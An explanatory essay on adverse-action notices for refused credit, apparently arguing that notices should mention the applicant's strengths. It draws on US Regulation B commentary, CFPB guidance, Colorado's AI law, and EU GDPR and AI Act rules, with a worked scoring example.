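When a lender's model outputs "refuse", the factors against the output are the applicant's strengths. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, explains in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must be ones the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help the applicant.

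The commentary does not require lenders to report factors that favoured the applicant. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used and up to four or five key factors, but only those that lowered the score.

For lenders that score applications, the commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, either the average of applicants who only just passed or the average of all applicants. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with at least 200 points:

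| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| Debts | 45 | 55 | 57 |
| Length of residence | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Payment history | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 195 | 200 | 237 |

This applicant did worse on income and debts than people who just passed, so the notice lists those as the reasons. Another applicant with the same figures except for an average payment history of 60 would get the same two reasons. The first applicant missed the pass mark by 5 points and the second by 25, so both notices would be accurate even though only the first applicant was close to getting a loan.

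The example also shows that the choice of baseline can change a factor's sign. Length of residence counted 5 points in the applicant's favour relative to people who just passed, but 15 points against relative to all applicants. Under the commentary, a lender could therefore list length of residence as the second most important reason for refusal or not list it at all. The comparison with people who just passed seems better, because applicants who ask why they were refused usually want to know what separated them from someone the lender accepted.

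A notice that included strengths would need to distinguish them from weaknesses. Lenders do not have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. If "payment history" appeared in the same list, the applicant would assume that it was a problem too. A better notice would be: "We refused your application because of your income and debts, despite your good payment history. You were 5 points short."

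Such a notice would serve the rule's purposes better than a list of weaknesses does. The CFPB's circular on complex algorithms, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), explains that notices discourage discrimination and help people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. An applicant who knows they were 5 points short can judge whether paying off a small debt is worth trying. If the notice leaves out their good payment history, they have a reason to ask whether the lender's records are complete.

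The circular also said that lenders must give accurate reasons even if their model is too complex to understand. It warned that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check those approximations. The warning would apply equally to a list of strengths, since a method that gets a factor's sign wrong could present a weakness as a strength.

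The CFPB withdrew this circular and many other guidance documents in May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Morgan Lewis's *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed it as withdrawn in April 2026. The withdrawal did not change the regulation, which still requires the principal reasons.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from July 21, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). But the core changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination and special lending programmes, not notices of refusal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the changes in October.

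From January 1, 2027, Colorado banks will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This includes any data that helped the applicant. But a list of data does not by itself show which items helped and which hurt, so an applicant could spot a wrong payment record without learning how much it mattered.

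### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough.

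Taken literally, "which data and how" covers data that favoured the applicant. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could do that by telling the refused applicant that 5 more points for income would have led to acceptance, without mentioning the payment history. The ruling therefore allows an explanation to include the applicant's strengths but does not clearly require it to.

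The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", but the Act does not specify whether these can include factors that counted against the decision. If an application failed by 5 points even though the applicant's payment history earned 20 points more than average, the payment history seems important enough to qualify.
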